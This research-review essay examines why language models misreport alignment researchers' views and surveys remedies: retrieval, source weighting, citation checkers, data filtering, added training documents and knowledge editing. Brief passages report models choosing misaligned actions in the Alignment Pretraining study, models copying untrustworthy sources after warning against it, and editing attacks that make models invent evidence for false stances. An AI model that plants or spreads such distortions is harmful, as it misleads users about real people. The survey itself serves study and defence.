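Testing the effect needn't require a separate training run for every question. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments at once while training models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data, and tests found little interaction between them. In one experiment, they added texts about invented entities and adjusted the texts' frequency every 1,000 training steps to keep learning close to a target level. By the end of training, a model in the one-billion-parameter class answered 25% of questions about these entities correctly, so a small model might learn too little about invented researchers to be informative.

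To test the effect on real researchers, experimenters could continue training a partly trained OLMo model, once with the distorted articles and once without them. Bordt and Pawelczyk released software for such experiments, and *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a similar procedure for replacing documents that mention both halves of a fact.

| Method | What a positive result would show | What would remain uncertain |
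|---|---|---|
| Counting passages | Models make more errors about people whose coverage is more distorted | Whether fame or something else explains both |
| OLMoTrace | The wording of the error appears in the training text | Whether the model learned the error there |
| Influence functions | Certain documents probably made the answer more likely | Whether the estimate is right |
| Removing articles and retraining | The error depends on those articles | How much other text contributes |
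| Controlled run | A more distorted mix causes more errors in that model | Whether much larger commercial models respond the same way |

### How many researchers, and how sure

Suppose a model gets 60 of the 300 questions wrong, an error rate of 20%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 0.045

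The true rate would then be about 20%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. That margin holds only if the 300 answers are independent, and they probably aren't. A model that has learned one false story about Halvard may get several questions about her wrong.

If answers about the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, and the margin grows by the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, to 6.2 points. Miller found that correcting for related questions could more than triple the margin on a real reading test, so 0.1 may be too low. The free software *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

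Adding researchers narrows the margin more than adding questions about each one. With the same correlation, 60 researchers and five questions each would give a margin of about 5.4 points. Thirty researchers and 20 questions each would give 5.5 points, but would require twice as many questions in total.

Asking the same question repeatedly reduces the noise from a model's varying answers, but the repeats don't count as new questions. The tester should average them, along with any paraphrases, into one score per entry. Two models, such as the pair from a controlled run, are best compared by subtracting their scores question by question. The same questions tend to be hard for both, and subtracting removes much of that shared variation.

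### What would count against the hypothesis

The test must check whether a model's errors match the distortions in the corpus. A high error rate alone wouldn't show that the model learned distortions from the web, since Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining produces errors even on error-free text. Suppose all 60 wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions are either the distortion or the decoy. If the model has no preference between them, the distortion should make up about 30 of the answers, and the number would usually fall between 22 and 38 by chance, or in a slightly wider range if errors cluster by person. Choosing the distortion 50 times and the decoy 10 times would support the hypothesis, provided the same model didn't favour the distortion as strongly for invented researchers.

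A split of 31 to 29 would count against the effect, especially if errors were no more common for researchers with heavily distorted coverage and swapping the mixes in a controlled run made no difference. Even if the models got 40% of the questions wrong, errors unrelated to the distortions in the corpus would have some other cause, such as guessing. The result would be less decisive if the search of the corpus had missed many distorted pages, or if the models in the controlled run were too small to learn either version.

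## Does giving the model the source fix the error?

Retrieval can correct a model's false account of a researcher, but only if the search finds the researcher's own words and the model relies on them over other people's versions. The tests described above don't use web search, but many people who ask a chatbot about a researcher will have it on, so the answers they get also depend on which pages the search finds. No published study appears to have tested whether retrieval corrects false accounts of alignment researchers, so the evidence here comes from news questions, scientific citations, and invented people and organisations.

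### From question to answer

A chatbot asked "What does Ines Halvard think about pausing AI?" may answer without searching. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of four search engines that write answers instead of listing links, reports that they seemed to rely on their training for about one in nine health questions. A model that answered from its training would repeat any distortion of Halvard's view it had learned.

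If the model does search, it first writes a query, such as "Halvard pause AI". Those words match a newspaper headline better than they match her essay, which might have the title "Conditions for a coordinated slowdown". The search could produce something like this:

| Rank | Page | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newspaper, 2023 | "Halvard calls on America to pause AI" |
| 2 | Technology site, 2023 | The same claim, credited to the newspaper |
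| 3 | Halvard's essay, March 2023 | "Governments should pause the training of more powerful models" |
| 4 | AI-written profile, undated | "Halvard is a leading advocate of a US pause" |
| 9 | Halvard's blog, 2025 | Nothing, because the software reads only the top few pages |

Her essay is on the list, but the excerpt seems to confirm the newspaper's version because it stops before her condition about China. The model never receives the post in which she changed her mind. The AI-written profile is realistic too, since *Synthetic Sources?* estimates that AI generated about 16% of the sources that the engines cited on politics, health and the environment.

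The model then chooses which pages to cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that answers contained between one and eight citations on average, mostly to pages from the search results. In records of real use, assistants cited between 1.7% and 34% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform. The cited pages tended to come from higher-ranked websites than the results as a whole, and a national newspaper would outrank a personal website.

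The model's training can also affect the choice. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Xie and colleagues that models prefer passages that agree with what they have already learned. If a model has learned that Halvard wants an American pause, the newspaper's version will agree with that, but her condition about China won't. Finally, the model writes its answer and adds a link. It may overgeneralise as it summarises, and it could give the newspaper's version while linking to her essay. Few readers would open the link to check.

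### An institution against an individual

Schuster and colleagues tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, choose between two documents that contradict each other. They used invented people, buildings and organisations, so the models had no earlier knowledge to fall back on. Each prompt contained two tables of facts that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to pick one of the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and calculated

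preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the first table's answer. If attributing the first table to a newspaper and the second to a private person raises P(A) from 50% to 62%, the model's preference for the newspaper is 12 percentage points.

Every model preferred a table with a source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of private people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to prefer newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, but an academic title only slightly increased their preference for a person. The ranking barely changed when the models could reply that the question had no answer, which most of them seldom did.

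This preference for institutional sources over individuals' pages would serve users fairly well on most questions of fact. On a question about Halvard's opinion, though, it favors a mistaken newspaper report over her own blog.

Repetition had an even larger effect. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media version that had extra support:

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
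|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to its version, even when the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When both users were named above a single table, the models still preferred the government version. The models therefore seem to have responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed.

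In the search results about Halvard, the false version has the authority of the newspaper's name and appears three times. But the experiment may exaggerate her disadvantage, since it repeated tables exactly, while news sites usually reword what they copy. Repetition could also help her if the search found an essay, an interview and a forum post that all stated her condition.

There is another reason to hope that models would do better on real researchers. Schuster and colleagues tested plain facts, without opinions or step-by-step reasoning, and they acknowledge that a source's expertise can matter more than its type. They mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model might similarly treat Halvard as the authority on her own opinions, but we can't tell from the experiment whether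 it would.

Telling models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a small model to give the same answer with and without repeated text, and also told it to consider credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original source preferences. The same method would reduce the extra weight a newspaper story gets from appearing three times, but it would also preserve the preference for newspapers over individuals, which is the other half of Halvard's problem.

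### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tested whether models ignore sources that no careful reader would trust. They generated documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. They gave each document a web address or other label, and instructed the model in the prompt to discard untrustworthy sources.

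| Task | Right response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question when the only relevant document is untrustworthy | "I don't know" | Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always |
| Answer when a good and a bad source disagree | Follow the good source | Models did much better, especially those that reason at length |
| Write a factual summary from a good and a bad source | Leave out the bad source's facts | Reasoning models did better, but none was fully reliable |

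All the models could identify the better sources when prompted, but they often copied from the worse ones anyway. Some did so after generating a warning against it in their reasoning. Larger models in the same family weren't consistently better than smaller ones.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, each with one article from Reuters and one from a website with a reputation for unreliability. They inserted a contradictory detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. Models generally did worse on these than on the generated documents, possibly because both articles read like news. An accurate report about Halvard and a distorted one would also look much alike.

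The models in this test included GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now well behind the best, and nobody appears to have rerun it on current models. More recent tests of chatbots have had mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on uncritically less often than search engines did, though AI summaries above search results did worse. In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about them. If the same happens with false claims about researchers, a post by Halvard correcting the newspaper may not be enough.

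A model could get a perfect score on the SMeL test and still give a wrong answer about Halvard, because the test rewards models for trusting reputable publications. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) also grades sources by type and subject, giving official legal sources a 5 and personal finance blogs a 2. Ranking blogs below official sources is sensible for law and money, but not for a researcher's opinions, because the researcher's own blog is the official source for those.

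### How AI assistants handle real people's words

One of the largest international studies of how AI assistants answer questions about the news comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) gives these results:

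| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any problem | 45% |
| Missing, wrong or unsupportive sources | 31% |
| Inaccuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact, or credited to the wrong person | 6% |
| Inaccurate direct quotation (only the 1,053 answers that contained quotations) | 12% |

One of the misquotations shows how a retelling can replace a person's words. ChatGPT wrote that Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, had called American tariffs a "stupid trade war". According to Radio-Canada, he had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and Radio-Canada's journalist thought the mistake probably came from those reports. The study can't show whether ChatGPT found the phrase in a search or learned it in training.

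In other cases, the cited source contained the correct version. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a minister's description of Ukraine's minerals deal as "balanced and fair", although the cited article named the minister. Perplexity changed a trade union leader's phrase "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Viktor Orbán's critics because SVT had reported other people's criticism. An assistant could similarly attribute a view to an alignment researcher who had only described it.

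Search didn't keep the answers up to date either. Three assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and one of them also gave the date he died. Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway" based on a BBC article from 2006. A blog post in which Halvard changes her mind would get far less coverage than a pope's death, so an assistant could easily miss it too.

Gemini raised the overall share of answers with significant issues to 45%. It had such issues in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other assistants had them in 30% to 37%. The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to claim sources it hadn't linked to. The 45% figure also comes from journalists who were judging how competitors for their audience had used their work, and who didn't rate articles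 by human reporters for comparison.

In the BBC's own data, the share of the assistants' answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The developers have since replaced the models, so current rates could be much lower. There doesn't seem to be a newer round, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures when the EBU called for stronger AI governance in July 2026.

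### How firmly a model holds what it reads

A model that reads a claim in a prompt usually doesn't treat it like something it learned in training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in a marked section of the prompt and asked questions that depended on them. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did this in about 9% of responses. In a related test, it went along with the false facts 30% of the time, but it named the prompt as the source in most of those responses.

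Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words as it processed a false fact. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of other false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. The belief rate on new facts rose to 86%, and the internal signs of falsehood largely disappeared. But the trained model gave up its beliefs under pressure more readily than models that had learned a specific fact from many documents.

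For questions about researchers, the ordinary model's tendency to cite its source is partly an advantage. A good answer about Halvard should include "According to her essay of March 2023", because errors are easier to check when the model states where its information came from. The risk comes when the user objects, "Are you sure? I read that she wants America to pause alone." Slocum and colleagues also found that models often abandoned facts from their instructions when challenged. A model that had learned the distortion in training might then return to it, even with her essay still in the conversation.

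A model might even resist a correct source because the source contradicts what it has learned, as happened when Qwen resisted false facts. But the Qwen models were fairly small, and the facts came without an author or a document. Models can also change their answers too easily, as they did when Xu and colleagues added misleading context. Whether a model follows a real essay probably depends on how strongly it learned the other version.

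### Checking an answer against its source

Software could check the answer before the user sees it, but current checkers are much better at artificial tests than at real citations. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a citing sentence and text from the cited paper, and asked whether the paper supported the sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They tested the models on 1,182 short scientific claims and on 222 real citations from prominent journals.

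The table shows F1 scores, which are high only when a checker finds most cases of a category and rarely raises false alarms. The scores in the first two columns are averages that weight the three categories equally. "Contradicted" in the last column includes real citations that the source only partly supports.

| Checker | Short claims | Real citations | Real citations, contradicted only |
|---|---|---|---|
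| Qwen with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task | 87.4 | 50.7 | 23.7 |
| Best prompted model, without fine-tuning | 84.9 | 43.3 | 24.3 |
| SciBERT, an older and much smaller model | 73.7 | 53.2 | 29.4 |

On real citations, every checker was poor at finding the errors that matter most, and the oldest model did best. Giving one model the full cited paper instead of selected sentences slightly reduced its score. With only 222 examples, small differences between checkers aren't reliable. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do somewhat better.

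The mistakes are worrying for reports of opinions. Before fine-tuning, the small Qwen model labelled 87% of the short claims as supported, apparently because they shared keywords with the source. It accepted a claim about vitamin B12 though the source never mentioned it. "Halvard wants America to pause AI" shares its main words with her essay, so a checker like this would probably approve it. After fine-tuning, models still sometimes missed key conditions in the citing sentence.

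Checking that a citation links to a relevant page is easier than checking that the page supports the claim, but it proves less. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated AI research agents, which write long reports from many web pages, on whether their links worked, whether the pages were relevant and whether they supported the claims. As the agents searched more, their factual accuracy fell, while their scores for working links and relevant pages stayed about the same. A false account of Halvard's views that linked to her essay would pass both of those checks.

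Simple software can reliably check only whether a quotation is exact, by searching the source for the words inside the quotation marks. That would have caught the altered remark about pay cuts, but it wouldn't catch a quotation that stops too early. For example, "Governments should pause the training of more powerful models" matches Halvard's words exactly but leaves out the part about China.

### A better set-up

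These findings suggest a procedure for questions about what someone thinks, though nobody appears to have tested it as a whole:

1. Search for the person's own essays, posts and recorded interviews first. Use news reports mainly to find them, and count several copies of one report as a single source.
2. Read the passage around the relevant sentence, looking especially for words such as "if", "unless" and "provided that".
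3. Quote the sentence with its conditions and give its date.
4. Name the question it answers. For Paul Christiano, "46%" is useless without "that humanity's future is irreversibly messed up within ten years of powerful AI".
5. Search again for anything the person has said since, and report a change of mind even if the user didn't ask about one.

For Halvard, the answer might be: "In March 2023 she supported a pause in training more powerful models, 'provided that the United States and China both sign up', and was about 60% sure it would do more good than harm. In 2025 she wrote that she had changed her mind." This answer is only slightly longer than the false version, and the user can check both statements through links to her own pages.

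When the search finds nothing by the person on the question, the answer should say so. The assistants in the EBU study seldom admitted they had no answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions. Perplexity found no coverage by a Georgian broadcaster of whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The same reasoning would lead a model to report that a researcher who has never written about pauses opposes them.

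## Can better training data or later editing correct the error?

Developers could probably prevent some false accounts of researchers by adding varied, accurate documents to a model's training text. Editing a finished model to correct a single opinion it attributes to a researcher is riskier, because current methods tend to damage what the model knows about that person's other views. Either remedy would also help when a chatbot answers without searching. The evidence comes from experiments on biology, AI behaviour, short books and American politicians, so applying it to alignment researchers takes some inference.

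### Filtering out false accounts

If a model never sees a distortion, it can't learn it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, showed that filtering can keep a whole subject out of a model. They wanted models that knew little about topics related to biological weapons, and trained several with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model extracted key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on risky biology.
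2. Software searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few to matter and stayed in.
3. The strict version of the filter removed all the others. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones.

When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance on the risky material. Their general knowledge didn't noticeably suffer. They also resisted relearning the material when trained further on about 300 million tokens of it. But they could still use a relevant passage in the prompt, so filtering wouldn't stop a model from reading Ines Halvard's essay.

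Filtering has worked less well against toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of training documents. Halvard's view on a pause fits that description, so filtering may work for it.

However, their filter identified topics by vocabulary. "Halvard wants America to pause" and "Halvard wants America and China to pause" use almost the same words, so a keyword filter would remove both or neither. To tell them apart, software would have to compare each page with her essay, which the checkers described earlier did poorly on real citations. Removing both would leave the model with no training data about her view, and its answers might then follow a stereotype.

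### A filter on talk of AI risk

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied whether models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. They wanted one model trained on almost no such text, so they built a filter to remove text about AI. The filter would have removed much of what alignment researchers write.

Their filter removed any document that named an AI safety organisation such as Redwood Research, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a technical term such as "RLHF", a training method Paul Christiano helped invent. It also removed documents that combined a word such as "AI" or "robot" with a word from several other lists, such as "dangerous" or "goals". Even a page that only defined alignment as getting AI to pursue the intended goals would match. In total, the filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

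Tice and colleagues' filter would have removed Christiano's statement on joining the OpenAI board, along with any newspaper article about him that mentioned OpenAI. They accepted such losses because they wanted to miss as little of the targeted text as possible, and they consider the filter unsuitable for commercial training. A more careful filter could keep researchers' essays, but someone would have to identify the pages they wrote.

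### Adding documents

In the same study, adding good text worked much better than removing bad text. Tice and colleagues trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For 2,671 of the scenarios, they had generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in another, and each set made up about 1% of one model's training text.

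| Training text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI content removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The difference persisted after both models received identical fine-tuning. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Filtering the web text as well made little difference. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

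Tice and colleagues measured which action a model expects an AI assistant to take, which is closer to a habit than to a fact about a named person. Neither their study nor *Deep Ignorance* measured what models believe about people. Still, both studies show that fairly small changes to the training mix can have large effects. A developer worried about Halvard might do better to add accurate documents about her than to try to find every distorted one. The quantities were large, though, at about 2,800 documents for each scenario and each kind of behaviour.

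Added documents also have to agree with one another. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their models even more ignorant by adding documents with false biology, and found no convincing benefit. They suspect this was partly because a language model had altered each document separately, so the falsehoods didn't form a coherent belief. A few hundred accounts of Halvard that each simplified her view differently might fail for the same reason.

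### What survives fine-tuning

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that later training can easily override the effect of added documents on a model's behaviour. They used midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, to teach models about an invented shipping business. In one version, the documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules when choosing crews, even when another crew would be cheaper.

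The researchers then fine-tuned a large model on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when they replaced just 164 of the examples with ones in which the dispatcher chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter called for. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as well as before.

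The fine-tuning barely affected what the model could state, which is mildly reassuring for direct questions such as "What does Halvard think about a pause?" The result is less reassuring for indirect questions, because a model might correctly recite her condition about China and still predict that she would support a bill for an American pause. The comparison is loose, since following a rule is different from predicting what someone else would do.

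In the same experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. The large model followed those two rules 53% of the time if midtraining had covered them and 19% if it hadn't. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the rules without giving examples of anyone following them. Documents about Halvard might therefore work better if they covered particular bills she had supported or opposed, as well as her general view.

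### Restating the original

Developers could also give a researcher's own writing more weight by repeating it in the training text, but repetition alone seems to do little. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested this with 265 articles and short books that models had learned little about. They continued training Llama 3 8B on these texts, then gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the texts. Some questions were about an author's opinions, so this is one of the more relevant experiments for researchers' opinions.

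Training on the original texts slightly lowered the model's accuracy. Rewriting them in different words helped, but each additional batch of paraphrases added less. Yang and colleagues had more success with a method that produces more varied documents:

1. A language model lists the important people, places and ideas in a text.
2. It takes two or three of them at a time and writes about how they are related in that text.
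3. The developer continues training the model on all the resulting documents, mixed with ordinary text.

This turned 1.3 million tokens of original text into 455 million tokens of training documents.

| What the model had | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No extra training and no documents | 39.5% |
| Training on the generated documents | 56.2% |
| Retrieved passages from the originals | 60.4% |
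| Both | 62.6% |

The generated documents produced about 80% as much improvement as retrieval did. Using both worked slightly better than using either alone.

It may seem odd that a model can learn more from documents that contain no new information. Yang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of links between ideas. Suppose Halvard's essay connects her with a pause in one paragraph and the pause with China's agreement in another. A model trained on the essay may learn both links without learning the one between Halvard and China's agreement. A new document about "Halvard and China" states that link outright. In their model, the share of links learned after t generated documents is approximately

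share = p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

where p is the share that the original states directly and C is roughly the further share that a reader could work out from it. Some links are easier to supply than others. For links of type k, μₖ is their proportion and aₖ is the chance that one new document supplies any particular one. Learning is fast at first, slows as only the difficult links remain, and stops at p + C. If Halvard never wrote what she would want if China signed a year late, no amount of restating could correctly teach a model the answer.

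The method expanded the original text by a factor of about 350. At that ratio, a 3,000-token essay would become about a million tokens, which is at the low end of the amount that instilled false facts in models in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. This is feasible for one essay, and perhaps for a few hundred.

The main danger is that the model writing the documents may distort the essay. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the model the source text as it wrote. But language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise, and one that often dropped "provided that the United States and China both sign up" would produce hundreds of documents with the same error. Training seems least able to filter out coherent errors like this one. A developer would at least need to check that most of the documents kept the condition.

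### Labelling sources

Developers could also keep every account and label it with its source. Halvard's essay might begin with "Ines Halvard, writing about her own views, March 2023", and a news report with "Newspaper article about Ines Halvard, March 2023". The label is part of the text, so the model can use it to predict what follows. If first-hand accounts agree with one another and second-hand accounts vary, the model might learn to rely more on those labelled first-hand.

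Two earlier experiments make this plausible. Allen-Zhu and Li's model learned much more from useful biographies when each began with the same marker, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model absorbed more from a source whose definitions had proved reliable. But both experiments used artificial facts and simple labels. Real labels would have to convey that a person is the best authority on their own opinions but not necessarily on anyone else's, since Halvard's essay, for example, might be the worst source for her critics' views.

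A date in the label would probably help a model tell her 2023 view from her later one. Labelling also requires less judgement than filtering, because people can usually agree on who wrote a page and when, even if they disagree about whether it is fair.

### A collection that already exists

Developers could start from the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, which holds 14,271 papers, blog posts, forum posts, video transcripts and other documents about alignment. According to *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI*, the dataset began as a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to do alignment research. Its sources include Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog, the website of the research institute MIRI, and selected posts from the forum LessWrong. Each entry has fields for the authors, date and web address, so many of the labels described above could come from the dataset.

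The public copy of the dataset was last updated in November 2023, according to Hugging Face, the website that hosts it. A commenter who works on the dataset confirms that this copy is out of date and that the code for collecting documents needs work, in a comment on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum post about a newer database of papers. The commenter describes themselves as the main bottleneck to fixing it. A model trained on the public copy couldn't learn from it that Christiano became more worried by 2026.

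The same commenter notes that the software doesn't collect comments. This matters because researchers often clarify their views in replies, as Christiano did in 2023. The newer database wouldn't fill this gap, because its creator found papers through citations and acknowledges that blog posts are underrepresented.

The dataset's documentation also warns that its LessWrong posts overemphasize doom and existential risk, and advises caution when training models on them. A collection of accurate quotations can therefore still give a false impression of the field if pessimists write more posts or volunteers select more of theirs. A model trained on it might attribute the typical LessWrong view to a researcher who rarely posts there.

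Tice and colleagues used documents from LessWrong and from this dataset, the best existing collection of alignment researchers' own words, to check that their filter caught the text it was meant to remove.

### Who decides what is accurate

Any of these remedies requires someone to decide which accounts are right, and that is sometimes hard. For example, Patel's and Mowshowitz's summaries of Christiano's November 2026 interview differ on what would have to happen before he would end a pause. A developer who removed either summary would take a side on what Christiano meant.

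Developers also have a stake in what their models say about researchers. A company that corrected accounts of its critics could easily make the criticism sound milder. Even an honest correction would look suspicious if nobody outside the company could see what had changed. Publishing the added documents and letting the researchers check them would help, although a researcher might also use the review to make an embarrassing old position look better.

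Adding researchers' own writing to the training data is easier to defend than deleting what others wrote about them. The company doesn't have to judge every news article, and the data can still include journalists' arguments that a researcher's actions contradict their stated view. But a company could still skew the data without lying, by adding Christiano's essays and leaving out those of someone less friendly to it.

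### Editing a finished model

Once a model is in use, the people who hold its weights can try to change a single fact with knowledge editing. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed alongside their work on where GPT-2 stores facts. ROME treats the feed-forward part of one layer as a lookup table. The numbers at the end of a person's name act as a key, k, and the layer's weights, W, turn the key into information about that person. To change an answer, ROME calculates the output v that would make the model give the new answer. It then adjusts the weights so that

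W′k = v

while changing the output for other keys as little as possible. This takes far less computing power than training the model again.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticizes the idea behind model editing and lists twelve open problems. Among them are that some edits have many unknown consequences and that models may not have beliefs an editor can change. Suppose a developer edits a model so that it describes Halvard as wanting a joint pause instead of an American one. The model should then also change its prediction of how she would respond to an American bill, but not its account of the essay that called her position naive. Even for a fact this small, nobody has a complete list of what else should change.

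### Editing opinions

The closest test is Cao and colleagues' benchmark of public figures, mentioned earlier. Its opinions came from OnTheIssues, a website that records politicians' positions from their speeches, votes and decisions. The final set covered 261 American public figures and 2,178 stances in 19 issue categories. It left out neutral positions and any stance that the two models tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, couldn't already recall.

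They used each method to make a model state the opposite of a person's real stance, for example that an opponent of higher taxes on the wealthy supports them. The eight methods were of three kinds:

- ROME changes the weights of one layer directly.
- Four methods fine-tune some of the weights on the new answer.
- Three others leave the weights alone and shift the model's internal activity while it answers.

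Another language model graded most of the answers for consistency, from 0 to 2. An answer scored 0 if it didn't clearly state the target opinion. It scored 1 if it stated the opinion but gave no evidence, or gave evidence that contradicted the opinion or lacked a proper source. It scored 2 if it stated the opinion and backed it up consistently. Multiple-choice questions were scored for accuracy.

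The table shows how editing with ROME affected Llama. In the first five rows, a higher result means that the model had learned the false stance. In the last two, it means that the model still gave true stances that the edit should not have changed.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about the stance | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Does the person hold the original stance? | 0.03 | 0.79 |
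| User insists on the original stance | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Multiple choice | 0% | 94.5% |
| Multiple choice, after reviewing the evidence | 1.7% | 33.0% |
| The same person's other stances | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| Other people's stances on the same issue | 1.74 | 0.75 |

The edited model scored 0.99 on the direct question, but it typically stated the false opinion without proper support. In one example, Mistral answered that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, then called this misleading because she advocates gun control. On multiple-choice questions, the edited model nearly always picked the false stance when it had to answer with a letter, but did so only a third of the time when it first went through the evidence. The edit changed the stance the model attributed to the person but left most of the supporting knowledge in place.

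The damage to the person's other stances is even more worrying. Before the edit, the model usually gave them correctly and with evidence, but afterwards it almost never did. This is probably because ROME uses the person's name as the key, so editing one opinion can interfere with every question about that person. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights, caused similar damage. It scored 1.00 on the direct question but reduced the score for the same person's other stances to 0.04 and for other people's stances on the issue to 0.01. The three methods that shifted internal activity did less damage, but they mostly failed to change the opinion.

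All the edits pushed the models towards a falsehood, so the benchmark doesn't test whether editing can correct a false account of someone's opinion. The models had already learned the right stance, and what else they had learned about the person worked against the edit. If a model had learned a distorted account of Halvard from many articles, that false evidence could work against a correction in the same way. True evidence could make the correction easier, but only if the model had learned it. There is also no obvious reason why a correction would do less damage to the model's account of her other opinions. Cao and colleagues also cite a 2025 benchmark that found limits to how well editing corrects models' real factual errors.

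The benchmark's edits also only replace "supports" with "opposes" or the reverse, whereas a correction for Halvard would have to add a condition, a degree of confidence and a date. Cao and colleagues also found a stronger attack that gets an edited model to invent evidence for the false stance, so editing could be more useful for spreading distortions than for correcting them. The study used small models and made one edit at a time, so newer methods may work better. For now, developers who want to correct a model's account of a researcher's position would probably do better to add documents and train the model further, then check its account of the researcher's other positions.

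### What a misreported researcher can do

Researchers can't choose a company's training text, but they can influence what is on the web. A sensible step is to publish one short, dated statement that contains the condition and is easy to quote, and then repeat its content in several wordings. Halvard's might read:

"As of March 2023, Ines Halvard supports a pause in training more powerful AI models only if the United States and China both sign up."

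The sentence puts her name before her view because a model learns facts about a person best when they follow the person's name, and a first-person essay may give the name only at the top. The date would make people less likely to mistake the statement for her current view after she changes her mind. Putting "only if" in the same sentence as "supports" makes it harder for a journalist to quote one without the other, or for search software to cut the passage off before the condition. The sentence is also short enough that people might repeat it instead of a slogan.

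The other wordings could go in an interview, a staff biography, a talk and a question-and-answer page. Each should keep the condition and change everything else, including the order of the facts. Halvard could also explain how her view applies to particular bills, which might help a model use the position as well as recite it. She should start with what she believes instead of "I do not want America to pause alone", because a model may learn to associate her name with an American pause but miss the "not". When she changes her mind, she should publish a new dated statement and link to it from the old one.

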